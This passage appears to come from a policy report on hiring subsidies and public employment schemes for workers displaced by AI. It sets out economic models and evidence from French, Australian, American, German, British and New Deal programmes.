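ln P = −[η ÷ (η + σ)] × ln(1 − s)

The table shows results for a 50 percent subsidy with η at 0.5 and several values of σ. The last column is in multiples of W's starting level.

| Labour supply elasticity | Rise in employment | Rise in pay | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 percent | 78 percent | 16 W |
| 0.5 | 19 percent | 41 percent | 4.4 W |
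| 2 | 32 percent | 15 percent | 2.4 W |
| Unlimited supply | 41 percent | none | 1.7 W |

The first row illustrates an occupation that hardly anyone can enter quickly, and is not an estimate for any trade. With σ at 0.1, a 10 percent pay rise brings in only about 1 percent more workers. When the subsidy arrives, every firm tries to hire about 40 percent more electricians, but there are not that many. The firms bid up pay until an electrician costs them almost as much after the subsidy as before it, and then they stop trying to expand. Their cost per worker has fallen by 11 percent, while electricians earn 78 percent more, so nearly nine-tenths of the subsidy has gone into higher pay. With W at $62,000, each additional job costs the government almost $1 million.

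The higher pay might lead more people to train, which would raise σ over the following years. In the meantime, a displaced clerk who is not an electrician gains nothing from the scheme.

For small subsidies, the cost per additional job is close to W × (1/η + 1/σ), so the two obstacles add together. With η at 0.5 and σ at 0.1, the cost is 2 + 10 = 12 times W. Making employers more responsive (raising η) could cut this by at most 2W, but doubling σ would cut it by 5W.

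Public hiring faces the same shortage. If the state hires 100 electricians at market pay, and the elasticities are again η = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, pay rises and private firms cut back. The total number of electricians at work grows by only about 17, because the share of public jobs that are additional in this model is σ ÷ (η + σ). Each additional job costs about 6 times W, which is less than with the subsidy but six times the best case. Both the subsidy and public hiring work far better if the jobs suit people who are already out of work.

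### Paying only for new hires

In the industry that grew from 100 workers to 141, the government paid half the wages of 100 people who would have had jobs anyway. Suppose it paid half the wages of only the other 41. The industry would still grow to 141, because a firm deciding whether to hire one more person compares the cost of that person with what the firm would earn from their work. The cost per additional job would fall from 1.7 times W to 0.5 times W, or $31,000.

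The same rule lowers the cost when workers are scarce, but part of the saving is illusory. The calculated cost falls from 16 times W to 0.9 times W. However, firms would then have to pay their existing staff 78 percent more without any subsidy, and many would shrink or close, so employment would rise by less than 6 percent.

Governments also cannot see how many people a firm would have employed without the subsidy. They can use last year's staff numbers as a baseline, but then a firm that was growing anyway gets paid for its growth. A firm that cuts five jobs instead of ten because of the subsidy gets nothing, unless the baseline allows for some decline.

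The best evidence on this kind of design comes from France, which announced in December 2008 that firms with fewer than ten employees would pay lower social contributions on new low-wage hires until the end of 2009. This hiring credit cut the cost of a minimum-wage worker by 12 percent and shrank to zero at 1.6 times the minimum wage. *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2014) compared firms just below the size limit with firms just above it, and found that employment in the smaller firms grew 0.8 percentage points faster over the year.

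By the end of the year, the credit had lowered these firms' total labour cost by only about 0.2 percent, so employment rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent cut in cost. This is far above the usual estimates because the money went only to new hires, who made up 26 percent of the staff at the firms that used the credit. Cahuc and colleagues calculate that employment would have risen by about 1.1 percent for each 1 percent cut if the same reduction had covered all staff, which is still higher than most of the estimates Lichter and colleagues collected. The French firms hired low-paid workers at a time of high unemployment, and the high minimum wage had probably kept some of those workers out of jobs.

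With an elasticity of 4, each additional job cost the government about a quarter of what the worker cost the employer. The cost was this low, even though 84 percent of the subsidised hires would have happened anyway, because the credit covered so little of each wage. Sixteen percent of the hires were additional and the state paid at most 12 percent of the cost of a hire, so a ÷ s was at least 1.3.

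Cahuc and colleagues then estimated the effect of paying firms only for jobs above a set baseline. The best baseline was 1 percent below the previous year's employment, which would have produced 1.8 times as many jobs from the same budget. With a higher baseline, the money would have gone mainly to firms that were going to expand fast anyway, and with a lower one it would have paid for more existing jobs. They add that the gain could be smaller in practice, because fewer firms might apply under more complicated rules and a firm that hires in March does not know whether it will have grown by December.

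The French credit was temporary, came as a surprise, and covered jobs whose pay hardly moved. These conditions would be hard to repeat in a lasting scheme for workers displaced by AI. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2017) estimates from simulations that a permanent credit would cost about four times as much per additional job. Firms have a reason to hire during a one-year credit, before they must bear the full cost again, but little reason to hurry if next year's hires will also attract the credit. If a permanent credit covered the whole economy, rising pay would roughly double the cost again. Together, these effects raise the cost per additional job from a quarter of a year's wages to about two years' wages, close to the 1.7 years' wages in the model where the government subsidises everybody.

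The French data also support the point about scarcity. Cahuc and colleagues divided local industries into four groups using an annual national survey that asked firms how many of their planned hires they expected to be difficult. The credit had a large effect on employment where hiring was easiest and no significant effect where it was hardest. Collective agreements and the high minimum wage kept pay from rising in response, so firms in the hardest group failed to find people. In the United States, where few construction workers are covered by such agreements, more of the money would probably go into higher pay.

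### What the government gets back

A person who would otherwise be out of work pays more tax and draws fewer benefits once they have a job. The net cost is therefore

net cost per additional job = (s × W ÷ a) − (saved benefits + extra taxes)

The savings arise only on additional jobs, because the other subsidised workers would have paid the same taxes anyway. Suppose the savings come to 30 percent of W, or $18,600 a year. The net cost of a wholly additional public job is then $43,400 instead of $62,000. For a 50 percent subsidy with η at 0.5, the net cost per additional job falls from about $106,000 to $87,000. Where workers are scarce, it falls only from about 16 times W to 15.6 times W, because the scheme creates few additional jobs and so saves little relative to what it spends.

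Cahuc and colleagues estimate that the French credit had a gross cost of about 700 euros a month for each additional job and saved about the same amount in unemployment and other benefits, so its net cost was roughly zero. They assume that each additional job took one person off the jobless count, and that this person would otherwise have drawn the same benefits as similar people. The estimate leaves out the economic cost of raising the taxes that paid for the credit, which would make the net cost higher, and the contributions that the new workers paid, which would make it lower.

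Savings would usually be smaller in the United States. Unemployment benefits would run out long before a three-year public job ended. Young people who have never had a job do not receive them, so most of the return on hiring that group would have to come through taxes.

Some of the tax revenue from a subsidised job may come after the job has ended. Mohr and Narayan compare applicants for the 2010 census who only just passed the hiring test with those who only just failed. In 2023, the people who got the job were 28 percentage points more likely to be in paid employment, and since 2010 they had earned nearly $6,000 a year more on average. At the combined payroll tax rate of 15.3 percent, those extra earnings bring in about $900 a year, or $12,000 over 13 years, before any income tax. This is a good return for a job lasting a few months. But it applies only to people on the margin of being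 hired, and census workers on average saw no lasting gain. A displaced claims clerk with ten years of references is probably more like the average census worker than the marginal one.

### Re-employment in "The AI Layoff Trap"

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of layoffs. A jobs scheme might also change how many people firms lay off, because workers who find new jobs keep spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this link in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

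In the model, N identical firms sell to the same customers, and many of those customers are the firms' own workers. Each firm decides what fraction of its tasks to hand to AI, which costs c per task against a wage of w. Every further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate that a number k sets. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products. When a firm lays someone off, the person recovers a fraction r of the old wage through a new job or a transfer, and loses the rest. The paper's symbol for this re-employment parameter is η, although it has nothing to do with the labour demand elasticity. Each layoff therefore costs the industry as a whole

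ℓ = λ × (1 − r) × w

in lost sales. The firm that made the cut saves the whole difference between w and c, but it bears only one Nth of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Between the limits of no automation and full automation, each firm therefore chooses

automation rate = (w − c − ℓ/N) ÷ k

while the rate that would give all the firms together the highest profits is

jointly best rate = (w − c − ℓ) ÷ k

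Firms automate more than is good even for their own shareholders. They all foresee this but do it anyway, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. If there were only one firm, it would not automate too much, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

Raising r shrinks the gap between the two rates. The table uses one set of the paper's illustrative values, with seven firms, AI costing 30 percent of the wage, λ at 0.5 and k at 1. In the first row r is 30 percent, as in the paper, and in the other two it is higher.

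| Share of lost pay recovered (r) | Tasks that firms automate | Jointly best rate | Pay lost, as a share of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 35 percent | 46 percent |
| 65 percent | 67.5 percent | 52.5 percent | 24 percent |
| 100 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent | none |

Firms lay off slightly more people when r rises, because former employees keep buying and each layoff reduces the firm's sales by less. The gap between the rate firms choose and the jointly best rate closes because the jointly best rate rises to meet the firms' rate. In this model, a jobs scheme makes layoffs less harmful but not less common.

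How much a real scheme would raise r depends on its additional share and on what the new jobs pay. A clerk who earned $40,000 and moves to a $30,000 building job has recovered 75 percent of the lost income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that r could exceed 100 percent, in which case firms would automate too little. They name the construction of data centres and energy infrastructure as a possible route, because its skilled jobs can pay more than the ones AI removes. They doubt that r is above 100 percent today, because displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in the past.

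The model is a good guide to the direction of these effects but not to their size. It covers one industry and one period, and owners in the basic version spend none of their profits on the industry's products. It has no central bank, which would normally cut interest rates when spending fell and so replace some of the lost sales. Raising r also costs nothing in the model, whereas a jobs scheme needs funding. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall as firms lay off many people, but concede that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show.

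Among the policies they compare, only a tax on each automated task lowers automation to the jointly best rate. With the values in the first row, the right tax is 30 percent of the wage per automated job. Casar's 3 percent tax on AI revenue would come to less than 1 percent of the wage, since AI costs 30 percent of the wage in this example. Even with the larger tax, firms would automate 35 percent of tasks, and the revenue would cover only about 43 percent of the pay that displaced workers would still lose.

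## How many subsidised hires would have happened anyway?

In the best-studied schemes, employers would have made most of the subsidised hires anyway, from about 59 percent for Australian apprentices to about 97 percent for America's main hiring tax credit. The Australian scheme is the closest precedent for a building programme, because it paid firms to take on carpenters, electricians and plumbers.

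### Half the wage of an Australian apprentice

In October 2020, during the pandemic, the Australian government offered to pay employers half the first-year wage of any new apprentice, up to A$7,000 a quarter or A$28,000 over the year. It later added 10 percent of the second year's wage and 5 percent of the third's. Employers could claim for anyone who started by 30 June 2022. Australia also registers trainees in offices, shops and hotels as apprentices, and the offer covered them on the same terms as apprentices in the skilled trades.

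Federal payments to employers of apprentices rose from A$360 million in 2018–19 to A$3.8 billion in 2021–22, according to the Australian Treasury's *Rapid evaluation of a COVID-era apprentice wage subsidy program* (2024). Before this increase, the standard payment for an electrical apprentice was A$1,500 after six months and A$2,500 on completion.

The Treasury's economists used what they call an event study to estimate how many apprentices would have started without the subsidy. From records of every apprenticeship since 2006, they built a model relating the number of starts each quarter to the season, hours worked, unemployment, job vacancies and business confidence. They used it to predict starts in 2020 to 2022 without a subsidy, and counted the difference between the predicted and actual numbers as the effect of the scheme.

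The design has no control group because the subsidy began everywhere on the same day, so anything unusual about those two years that the model leaves out looks like an effect of the subsidy. Bowers, Rehill and Slaven (2026), in *A Rapid Evaluation of Australia's COVID-Era Apprentice Wage Subsidy Programs*, offer two checks. The model predicts the national slump in starts in early 2020, before the subsidy began, fairly well. The estimated effect in Western Australia, which escaped most of the lockdowns, is also about the same as elsewhere. The closure of Australia's borders to foreign workers weakens the second check, because it applied in every state and may have pushed employers towards training locals. The vacancy figures in the model would capture only part of that.

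Employers took on about 466,000 apprentices and trainees while the offer was open. An estimated 191,000 of them (95 percent confidence interval 154,000 to 222,000) were hired because of the subsidy. On that estimate, 41 percent of starts were additional and 59 percent would have happened anyway. The additional hires raised starts 70 percent above the level the model predicts without the scheme. The increase was 63 percent in the skilled trades, where 39 percent of starts were additional, and 75 percent in other occupations, where 43 percent were additional.

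The estimates for the main building trades are lower. Starts rose by around 40 percent for carpenters and electricians, which implies that 29 percent of those starts were additional, and by 30 percent for plumbers, which implies 23 percent. These estimates come from smaller samples, but every trade the evaluation singles out, from panel beating to cookery, is below the 63 percent average, so the average may be too high. Planners of a construction scheme would be wiser to assume that a quarter to a third of the hires are additional.

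Trade starts roughly doubled in the first and last quarters and rose by about 50 percent in between. Employers rushed to hire at the start because the government had announced a limit of 100,000 places, which it lifted in March 2021. They rushed again at the end to sign people up before the offer closed. Some of those late starts would have happened a few months later anyway, but the evaluation counts them as additional. Starts then returned to about their earlier level, so employers probably brought forward only a modest number.

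### Extra apprentices who were not extra workers

Some of the additional apprentices were not additional workers, because firms re-registered existing employees as trainees to claim half their wages. One accounting firm enrolled all but one of its staff in a traineeship in workplace health and safety. In extreme cases, employees did not know they had become trainees. Brokers arranged the paperwork in return for a share of the subsidy, in some cases the whole first quarterly payment, worth up to A$7,000 per trainee.

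The government tightened the rules after three weeks. Outside the trades, a firm could now claim for at most 30 existing staff, and only if it moved them to more secure contracts, such as from casual to part-time work. A company with several business registrations could still move a worker from one to another and present them as new, and a casual employee who had worked at a firm for 11 months still counted as new. The people the Treasury interviewed disagreed about whether the change ended the abuse or barely reduced it.

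Some of the 191,000 were relabelled staff, so the additional share is lower than 41 percent if we count jobs instead of apprenticeships. The evaluation does not estimate how many were relabelled. By 2021 the labour market was also tight, and many of the new apprentices would otherwise have been working somewhere else. Moving them into apprenticeships helps a government that wants more electricians, but it does much less to reduce unemployment.

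Relabelling was rare in the skilled trades. Apprentices there often have to attend classes in person one day a week, mostly at public colleges, and an employer cannot easily relabel a receptionist as an apprentice plumber. Training for office and retail work is often online, and for-profit companies provide much of it.

The cancellation figures fit this account. Eighteen months after starting, the dropout rate for trade apprentices was almost unchanged, at 0.7 percentage points below that of earlier cohorts. The rate for trainees in other occupations rose by about 7 points, on top of a usual rate of 30 to 40 percent. The other occupations had 68,000 more starts than the trades, but after 18 months both groups had about the same number of people still training or qualified. Nearly seven times as many office managers started as predicted, and their cancellation rate was among the highest.

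By March 2024 the scheme had cost A$7.5 billion, or about A$16,000 for each of the 466,000 starts. The cost per additional start was about A$40,000, with a range of A$30,000 to A$50,000. The evaluation puts the cost per additional completion at A$80,000, with a range of A$60,000 to A$90,000. This is a forecast, because few of the apprentices had had time to finish. It uses recent completion rates, which are just over half in the trades, adjusted for the cancellations seen so far. Additional starts in the trades cost more than the average, but the Treasury suggests that they were better value, since nobody can become a licensed electrician without an apprenticeship.

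Climate Control News' *Wage subsidies a success* reports on another study, which estimates a cost of A$32,000 per additional place. The study concludes that enough people want to be apprentices, and that the main obstacle is employers' reluctance to hire them.

Bowers and colleagues cite a 2012 Deloitte Access Economics analysis of older Australian schemes, in which the cost per additional start ranged from about A$6,500 to A$47,400. The most expensive scheme was for mid-career apprentices, who are more like displaced claims clerks than school-leavers are.

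A 2019 trial paid regional employers 75 percent of an apprentice's wage in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, in occupations with shortages. It supported 2,715 starts, but total regional starts rose by only 523 that year. If the scheme caused the whole rise, about a fifth of the supported starts would not have happened without it. That share rises to about a quarter if starts would otherwise have kept falling at their earlier pace.

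During the pandemic the government also paid small and medium firms half the wages of their existing apprentices, spending A$1.9 billion on more than 150,000 people. The evaluation of that scheme only tracked totals over time, so there is no good estimate of how many of those apprentices would have lost their places without the subsidy.

### The American tax credits

The Work Opportunity Tax Credit, which covered 40 percent of a new hire's first $6,000 of pay, seems to have had almost no effect on who got hired. Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver (2026), in *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies*, compared workers and firms affected by the credit with similar ones that were not, using several methods and linked government records from Wisconsin. They found no effect on hiring, earnings or how long people stayed in their jobs, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out large effects. Leahey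 (2026), in *Week in Insights*, reports their estimate that about 97 percent of the subsidised hires would have happened anyway. If every claim were for the maximum of $2,400, each additional hire would have cost about $80,000.

Earlier studies found slightly more favourable results. *The Effects of an Employer Subsidy on Employment Outcomes* compares eligible workers with otherwise similar people and finds small gains in employment and wages that soon faded. A predecessor, the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, ran from 1979 to 1994. *Does the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit Create Jobs at Subsidized Firms?* estimates from a survey of more than 3,500 employers that each subsidised hire produced between 0.13 and 0.3 new jobs at the firm, an additional share of 13 to 30 percent. Employers' survey answers are weaker evidence than the Wisconsin records.

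The small size of the credit does not fully explain the failure. The average worker certified for it earned about $9 an hour, and the median job lasted less than a year, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Soon-To-Expire Work Opportunity Tax Credit Has Not Been Working*. Six months of full-time work at that wage pays $9,360, and a $2,400 credit is 26 percent of that. With a labour demand elasticity of 0.5, a subsidy of that size should make about 14 percent of hires additional, but the measured figure is nearer 3 percent.

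Jain and colleagues also collected data on how firms hire, which suggest a simpler reason. Many firms did not ask applicants whether they qualified for the subsidy. Many of those that did ask kept the answer from hiring managers, apparently because they feared discrimination claims. Managers who do not know that an applicant comes with a subsidy cannot take the subsidy into account. Large companies could still check their records after hiring and claim the credits they were owed. In Wisconsin, half of all credits went to 48 corporations.

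Congress let the Work Opportunity Tax Credit lapse at the end of 2025 and had not renewed it by July 2026 (StaffingHub, 2026). A permanent extension would cost $19 billion over ten years, according to official estimates cited in Arnold Ventures' *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit Does Not Work to Increase Opportunity* (2025), which argues against renewal.

State governments have tried many other designs. The economists Neumark and Grijalva collected 147 state hiring credits from around 1970 to 2012 and compared job growth in states that introduced one with growth in other states. According to Cahuc and colleagues' summary, credits for hiring the unemployed seem to have raised employment moderately during recessions. Credits that let the state reclaim its money from firms that missed their job targets also seem to have raised employment.

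Of the 147 credits, 143 paid only for jobs above some threshold, so the threshold cannot explain why only some succeeded. The chance of having to repay the money may have made firms take their targets more seriously.

### France and Germany

The strongest evidence on any of these schemes comes from the French hiring credit of 2008 to 2009, where 84 percent of the subsidised hires would have happened anyway. Firms could not shrink to qualify, because the government kept the plan secret until the day it took effect and judged each firm's size by its staff numbers before the announcement.

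The comparison between firms just below and just above the ten-employee limit also holds up. Employment growth in the two groups moved in parallel from 2006 to 2008. When Cahuc and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the credit had begun in 2006 or 2007, they correctly found no effect.

French firms did not dismiss people and refill their jobs to collect the hiring credit, as critics of such credits fear. Dismissals rose no faster than hiring would explain, and the rules excluded any firm that had recently laid someone off from the same job for economic reasons. Firms also did not cut existing staff's hours when they took on new hires. There was no sign of crowding out, since firms just above the credit's size limit did no worse in places where more of the hires at smaller firms nearby were subsidised. But the credit covered only about 1 percent of all jobs in the economy, and a scheme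 for millions of displaced workers could have effects that did not appear at that scale.

Germany's training bonus, which paid employers who took on disadvantaged school-leavers as apprentices, did worse. An official evaluation by Bonin and colleagues in 2013 found that it did little to increase apprenticeship starts, and Bowers and colleagues report that most employers would have made the same decision without it. Youth unemployment fell under a Czech scheme of subsidised traineeships for young people, but there was some evidence that the trainees replaced regular staff (substitution).

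The German bonus and the main American credit were for people employers were thought to avoid, while the Australian and French schemes were open to a much wider range of workers. Neumark concluded in a 2013 survey of the research that credits for narrow disadvantaged groups tend to fail, partly because the subsidy signals to employers that the worker is a poor choice. The gains from state credits for the unemployed do not quite fit this pattern, but many capable people are out of work in a recession, so employers can infer less from a person's unemployment. Displaced office workers might also escape the stigma if employers come to see AI layoffs as bad luck.

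### Paying the whole wage in Britain

Britain's Kickstart scheme went further. Between September 2020 and March 2022, employers could claim 100 percent of the minimum wage for 25 hours a week over six months, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Evaluation of Kickstart*. Placements were for people aged 16 to 24 who were on benefits and at risk of long-term unemployment. The department's *Executive summary* (2024) reports 163,000 placements, which add up to only about 51,000 job-years of 40 hours a week because each was part-time and lasted six months.

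Employers had to show that the jobs would not have existed without the money. But according to FE Week's *Kickstart breaks down*, the department assumed before the scheme began that only half of the economic output from the placements would be additional, and calculated that the figure could be as low as 30 percent. These are planning assumptions, and nobody measured the outcome. The National Audit Office's *Employment support* found that the department had only limited assurance that the scheme was working as intended.

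Among the young people who took part, 11 more out of every 100 were in unsubsidised work two years later than in a similar group who had not taken part, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Kickstart Scheme*. The scheme may have created fewer than 11 extra jobs for every 100 placements, because some participants may have taken posts that other applicants would have filled. A government may still think it worth paying for, since months without work early in their career can hold young people back for years.

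| Scheme | Subsidy | Additional share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, apprentices, 2020–22 | 50 percent of first-year wage, then 10 and 5 percent | 41 percent of starts | Model of past trends, no control group |
| France, small firms, 2008–09 | Up to 12 percent of the cost of a low-paid hire | 16 percent | Comparison with slightly larger firms |
| US, Work Opportunity Tax Credit | 40 percent of the first $6,000 of pay | About 3 percent | Government records from Wisconsin |
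| US, Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, 1979–94 | Credit for hiring from certain groups | 13 to 30 percent | Survey of employers |
| Germany, training bonus | Payment for hiring disadvantaged school-leavers | Small | Official evaluation |
| Britain, Kickstart, 2020–22 | 100 percent of the minimum wage, 25 hours a week | 50 percent, perhaps 30 | Official assumption about output |

### What raised the additional share

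Hiring subsidies in France and the American states worked better when the labour market was weak. In Australia, apprentice starts rose sharply even as employers were competing for staff, but that figure counts apprenticeships and is weak evidence of how many more people were in work. The Australian Treasury also warns that its results may not apply when employers are not hiring. AI may displace office workers while builders are still busy, and a subsidy to builders would then face the conditions under which the French credit failed.

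Small firms also seem to respond more. In Australia, average starts per quarter rose by 98 percent at firms with fewer than 20 employees, compared with the same quarters three years earlier, but by 29 percent at firms with 200 or more. Part of that gap comes from the limit of 30 existing workers per employer. Another part may come from the fact that the owner of a six-person roofing firm both chooses the worker and pays the wages, whereas the manager of a large store may never see the tax credit.

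However, some Australian research finds that the employers who respond most to subsidies are small, have few ties to the rest of their industry and have lower apprentice completion rates. Other studies find the strongest response among employers with a long record of hiring apprentices. Among firms that employ bricklaying apprentices, 27 percent belonged to a group that was sensitive to subsidies and had completion rates above 90 percent, so paying part of the subsidy on completion might attract such firms.

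Paying only for net new hires is the most direct way to cut deadweight, and might have nearly doubled the number of jobs the French budget created. It would also have stopped most of the relabelling of existing staff as trainees in Australia, because relabelling does not add anyone to the payroll. Kickstart's rule had the same aim, but it depended on what employers said they would otherwise have done, which is much harder for a tax office to check than a headcount.

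Rules meant to exclude hires that would have happened anyway make a credit more complex. French firms claimed their credit for only 47 percent of qualifying hires, although the form was a single page. American politicians have disagreed about whether such rules are worthwhile. In 1977 the Carter administration proposed a credit for all new hires, and Congress restricted it to growing firms. In 2009 the Obama administration proposed a credit for growing firms, and Congress replaced it with a payroll tax exemption for hiring unemployed workers, whether or not the firm grew.

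In Australia, licensing did not raise the share of subsidised starts that would not have happened otherwise, which was slightly lower in the trades than elsewhere. But it made those extra starts more valuable, because the training was real and trade apprentices dropped out no more often than before. Licensing also creates a register of apprentices in each trade, which gives the government a baseline that is hard to fake. A building scheme could pay each firm only for electrical or plumbing apprentices above the number it had registered the year before, provided colleges had places for them. In Australia, some apprentices had to wait six to twelve months for a place on their course.

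## What did past public hiring schemes achieve?

Public hiring avoids the main weakness of hiring subsidies but can still displace other jobs. Governments have put millions of people to work this way within months, though many studies find that total employment rose by much less than the number hired.

### The Works Progress Administration

The Works Progress Administration (WPA) had 220,000 people on its projects in August 1935 and 3.0 million six months later, according to its *Final Report on the WPA Program* (1946). The Civil Works Administration, an earlier New Deal scheme, hired even faster. It began in November 1933, employed four million people that winter and closed in March. Schemes like these employed between 4 and 7 percent of the American labour force in the 1930s. The same share today would be 7 to 12 million people, more than the 5 million displaced workers in the middle scenario.

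The WPA could hire quickly because it chose work that needed many workers and little machinery. Roads and streets took up about 39 percent of all hours worked. Federal wage payments made up 69 percent of the programme's $13 billion cost, which the federal government shared with local sponsors. Its workers built or improved 651,000 miles of road and 125,000 buildings, and laid 24,300 miles of sewers. Workers averaged only 114 hours a month, so their total hours equal about 9 million job-years at 40 hours a week, or roughly one full-time year for each of the 8.5 million people who took part.

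Heavy construction started much more slowly. A separate agency, the Public Works Administration, lost time in 1933 because states and cities had few projects ready to build. The WPA's final report urged governments to prepare plans well before the next slump. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours direct public hiring, has warned that American governments probably lack the managers to do it on a large scale at short notice.

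Local officials admitted people to WPA jobs if their household's income fell below a standard budget. Pay averaged $54.33 a month, and the hourly rate was about half what private contractors paid on government building projects. The WPA kept the rate low to avoid competing with private employers.

### Did the WPA take workers from private firms?

Employers during the New Deal complained that work relief made it harder for them to hire, and Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2010), in *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, found some support for them. They collected monthly data on private employment, private earnings and relief spending for 44 cities. Their statistical model predicts each variable from the previous nine months of all three, after removing nationwide shocks and lasting differences between cities. They then traced what happened after a city's relief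 spending rose by more than the model predicted.

From 1936 to 1939, private employment fell after a rise in Works Progress Administration (WPA) spending. In Cleveland, a rise large enough to pay for 35,200 extra months of WPA work led to a loss of about 23,500 months of private work over three years. That is 0.66 private jobs lost for each WPA job, so only about a third of the WPA jobs added to total employment. The loss was 0.92 in New York and 1.33 in Los Angeles, where total employment would have fallen.

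These numbers are surprising because unemployment stayed above 9 percent throughout the decade, even when people on relief work are not counted as unemployed. Neumann and colleagues think the reason was the security of relief work. A private job might end within weeks, whereas 16 percent of the people on relief work in February 1936 were still there three years later without a break, despite a limit of 18 months. Workers who could stay on relief work could hold out for better pay, and private earnings did rise slightly. WPA investigators found few people who had refused a private job, but employers who had to offer more to attract applicants could not have named the people who never applied.

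The estimates are uncertain. In a separate test by Neumann and colleagues, past WPA spending did not significantly help to predict private employment. The sample has no southern cities, and California is its only western state. Earlier studies by Robert Fleck, Ben Bernanke, and John Wallis and Daniel Benjamin found no effect of relief on private employment. An unpublished study of states by Wallis and Benjamin found a loss of about half a private job for each relief job. Half is a reasonable middle figure, but the evidence is compatible with anything from no loss of private jobs to one lost for each relief job.

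The effect of past schemes on private employment seems to have depended on both timing and pay. Near the bottom of the Depression, private employment rose after general relief, a mixture of cash aid and low-paid work. In Cleveland, every 8.6 months of aid to a household came with one extra month of private work, probably because families spent the money. But private employment fell after spending on the Civil Works Administration, which operated in the same period and paid close to market wages.

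Narayan, in *Large-Scale Public Hiring, Wages, and Community Outcomes*, used differences in the WPA's pay schedule to study the effect of pay. Higher wages brought more people into the programme without reducing unemployment, so some of the extra workers may have come from private jobs, although the study did not test this. Higher pay did help families, as teenage boys in WPA households were less likely to leave school early. For a plan such as Khanna's, with jobs at $60,000, the employment results suggest that generous pay would do more to attract people who already have work than to reduce unemployment.

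### The 2010 census

Workers on the 2010 census were more like today's office workers than the WPA's road crews were. They went door to door collecting answers or worked as clerks and supervisors. About 70 percent of those hired had scored 90 or more out of 100 on the hiring test, and among applicants with those scores, between 41 and 69 percent had a college degree. The 850,000 jobs were short and often part-time, and Richards (2011), in *The 2010 Census*, puts the addition to American payrolls at only 564,000.

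Bee and Narayan (2026), in *Large-Scale Public Hiring and Labor Market Outcomes*, linked the records of census job applicants to their tax forms up to 2023. The census chose the better candidates, so simply comparing people who got the job with people who didn't would be misleading. Instead, they compared applicants who scored just above and just below the pass mark on the hiring test. The test had 30 multiple-choice questions, and applicants needed a score of 70, or about ten correct answers. People who scored 68 and 70 are very similar, and one lucky guess can separate them, but normally only those who scored 70 could get a job. If people just above the mark are more often in work years later than people just below it, the census job is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

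Passing the test raised the chance of getting a census job by only 6 percentage points, because most people with low scores were too far down the list. It raised the chance of having any job with an employer in 2010 by 3.7 points. If passing made a difference only through the census job, the whole increase came from those 6 people in every 100, and about 61 percent of them (3.7 divided by 6) would otherwise have had no job with an employer that year. The same method gives the 28-point effect in 2023.

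For other applicants, Bee and Narayan used the lists from which managers hired. Managers worked down each list, which ranked people by score and put those with equal scores in random order. By comparing people with the same score at different places on a list, Bee and Narayan found that a census job raised the chance of employment in 2010 by 22 percentage points, but that the effect had gone by 2011. The 2010 effect was 46 points for people with scores of 70 to 80 and 16 points for those with scores above 90, so about 84 in 100 of the best-qualified hires would have earned a wage that year anyway. This measure understates how much the job helped them, because it counts someone who found work in November after ten months without a job as employed for the year.

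The lasting gains were confined to a small group. Men accounted for almost all of them, and they disappear when the second method covers everyone who scored between 70 and 80. People in this group who were fired, or who worked fewer than 40 hours, later did as well as the rest. Bee and Narayan suggest that passing a background check for a trusted job may have mattered more than the experience itself, though they cannot be sure.

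Temporary census work did not noticeably damage the careers of better-qualified people, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in their later employment. But in 2010 employers saw odd jobs on many good applicants' records, and they may be less forgiving of such jobs when unemployment is low.

Census hiring also seems to have displaced little other work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Impact of 2010 Census Hiring on the Unemployment Rate* (2020) estimates that 40 percent of people hired in the May 2010 surge already had a job and 33 percent were unemployed. Yet *Does Census Hiring Stimulate Jobs Growth?*, which covers American censuses since 1950, finds that total employment rises by almost exactly one job for each census job. These findings are compatible because some people kept their old job and did census work in the evenings. When others left their job, or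 never took the private job they would otherwise have found, the employer could hire someone else. A scheme for displaced workers could have the same effect if enough people were looking for work.

### Grants to American cities and jobs for young Britons

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, in force from 1973 to 1982, paid American state and local governments to train unemployed and disadvantaged people and to hire them for public services. At its height in 1978 it funded more than 700,000 public service jobs. Casar's bill would also distribute its money through grants, so it could have the same main problem as the 1970s scheme.

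A city short of money has a strong incentive to use a job grant to pay staff it would have employed anyway. The economists George Johnson and James Tomola estimated in 1977 that this substitution would cancel out nearly all the new jobs within about two years. Researchers led by Richard Nathan, who sent observers to local governments, estimated that it affected roughly a fifth of the jobs. Much of the gap comes from method, because statistical estimates require a guess about what cities would have spent without the grants, while observers rely on what officials are willing to admit. Congress later limited the jobs mainly to poorer people who had been out of work for longer, and capped their pay. These rules make it harder for cities to replace regular staff with subsidised workers, but they would also exclude most office workers who had just lost well-paid jobs.

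Britain's Future Jobs Fund, a forerunner of Kickstart, ran from 2009 to 2011. It paid councils, charities and other bodies up to £6,500 for each six-month job, mostly for people aged 18 to 24 who had been on benefits for a long time. It supported about 105,000 jobs, each for at least 25 hours a week at the minimum wage or more. In 2012 the Department for Work and Pensions found that, two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in unsubsidised work than similar young people who had not taken part. This matches the later result for Kickstart and has the same weakness as a measure of additional jobs.

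### A job guarantee in one Austrian town

Marienthal, part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, was the subject of a famous 1933 study of mass unemployment after its only factory closed. In a trial from October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job there to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Most then worked for a social enterprise that carried out projects for the town, and others had subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. The jobs paid at least the minimum in the collective agreement. Nobody who completed the training turned down the job.

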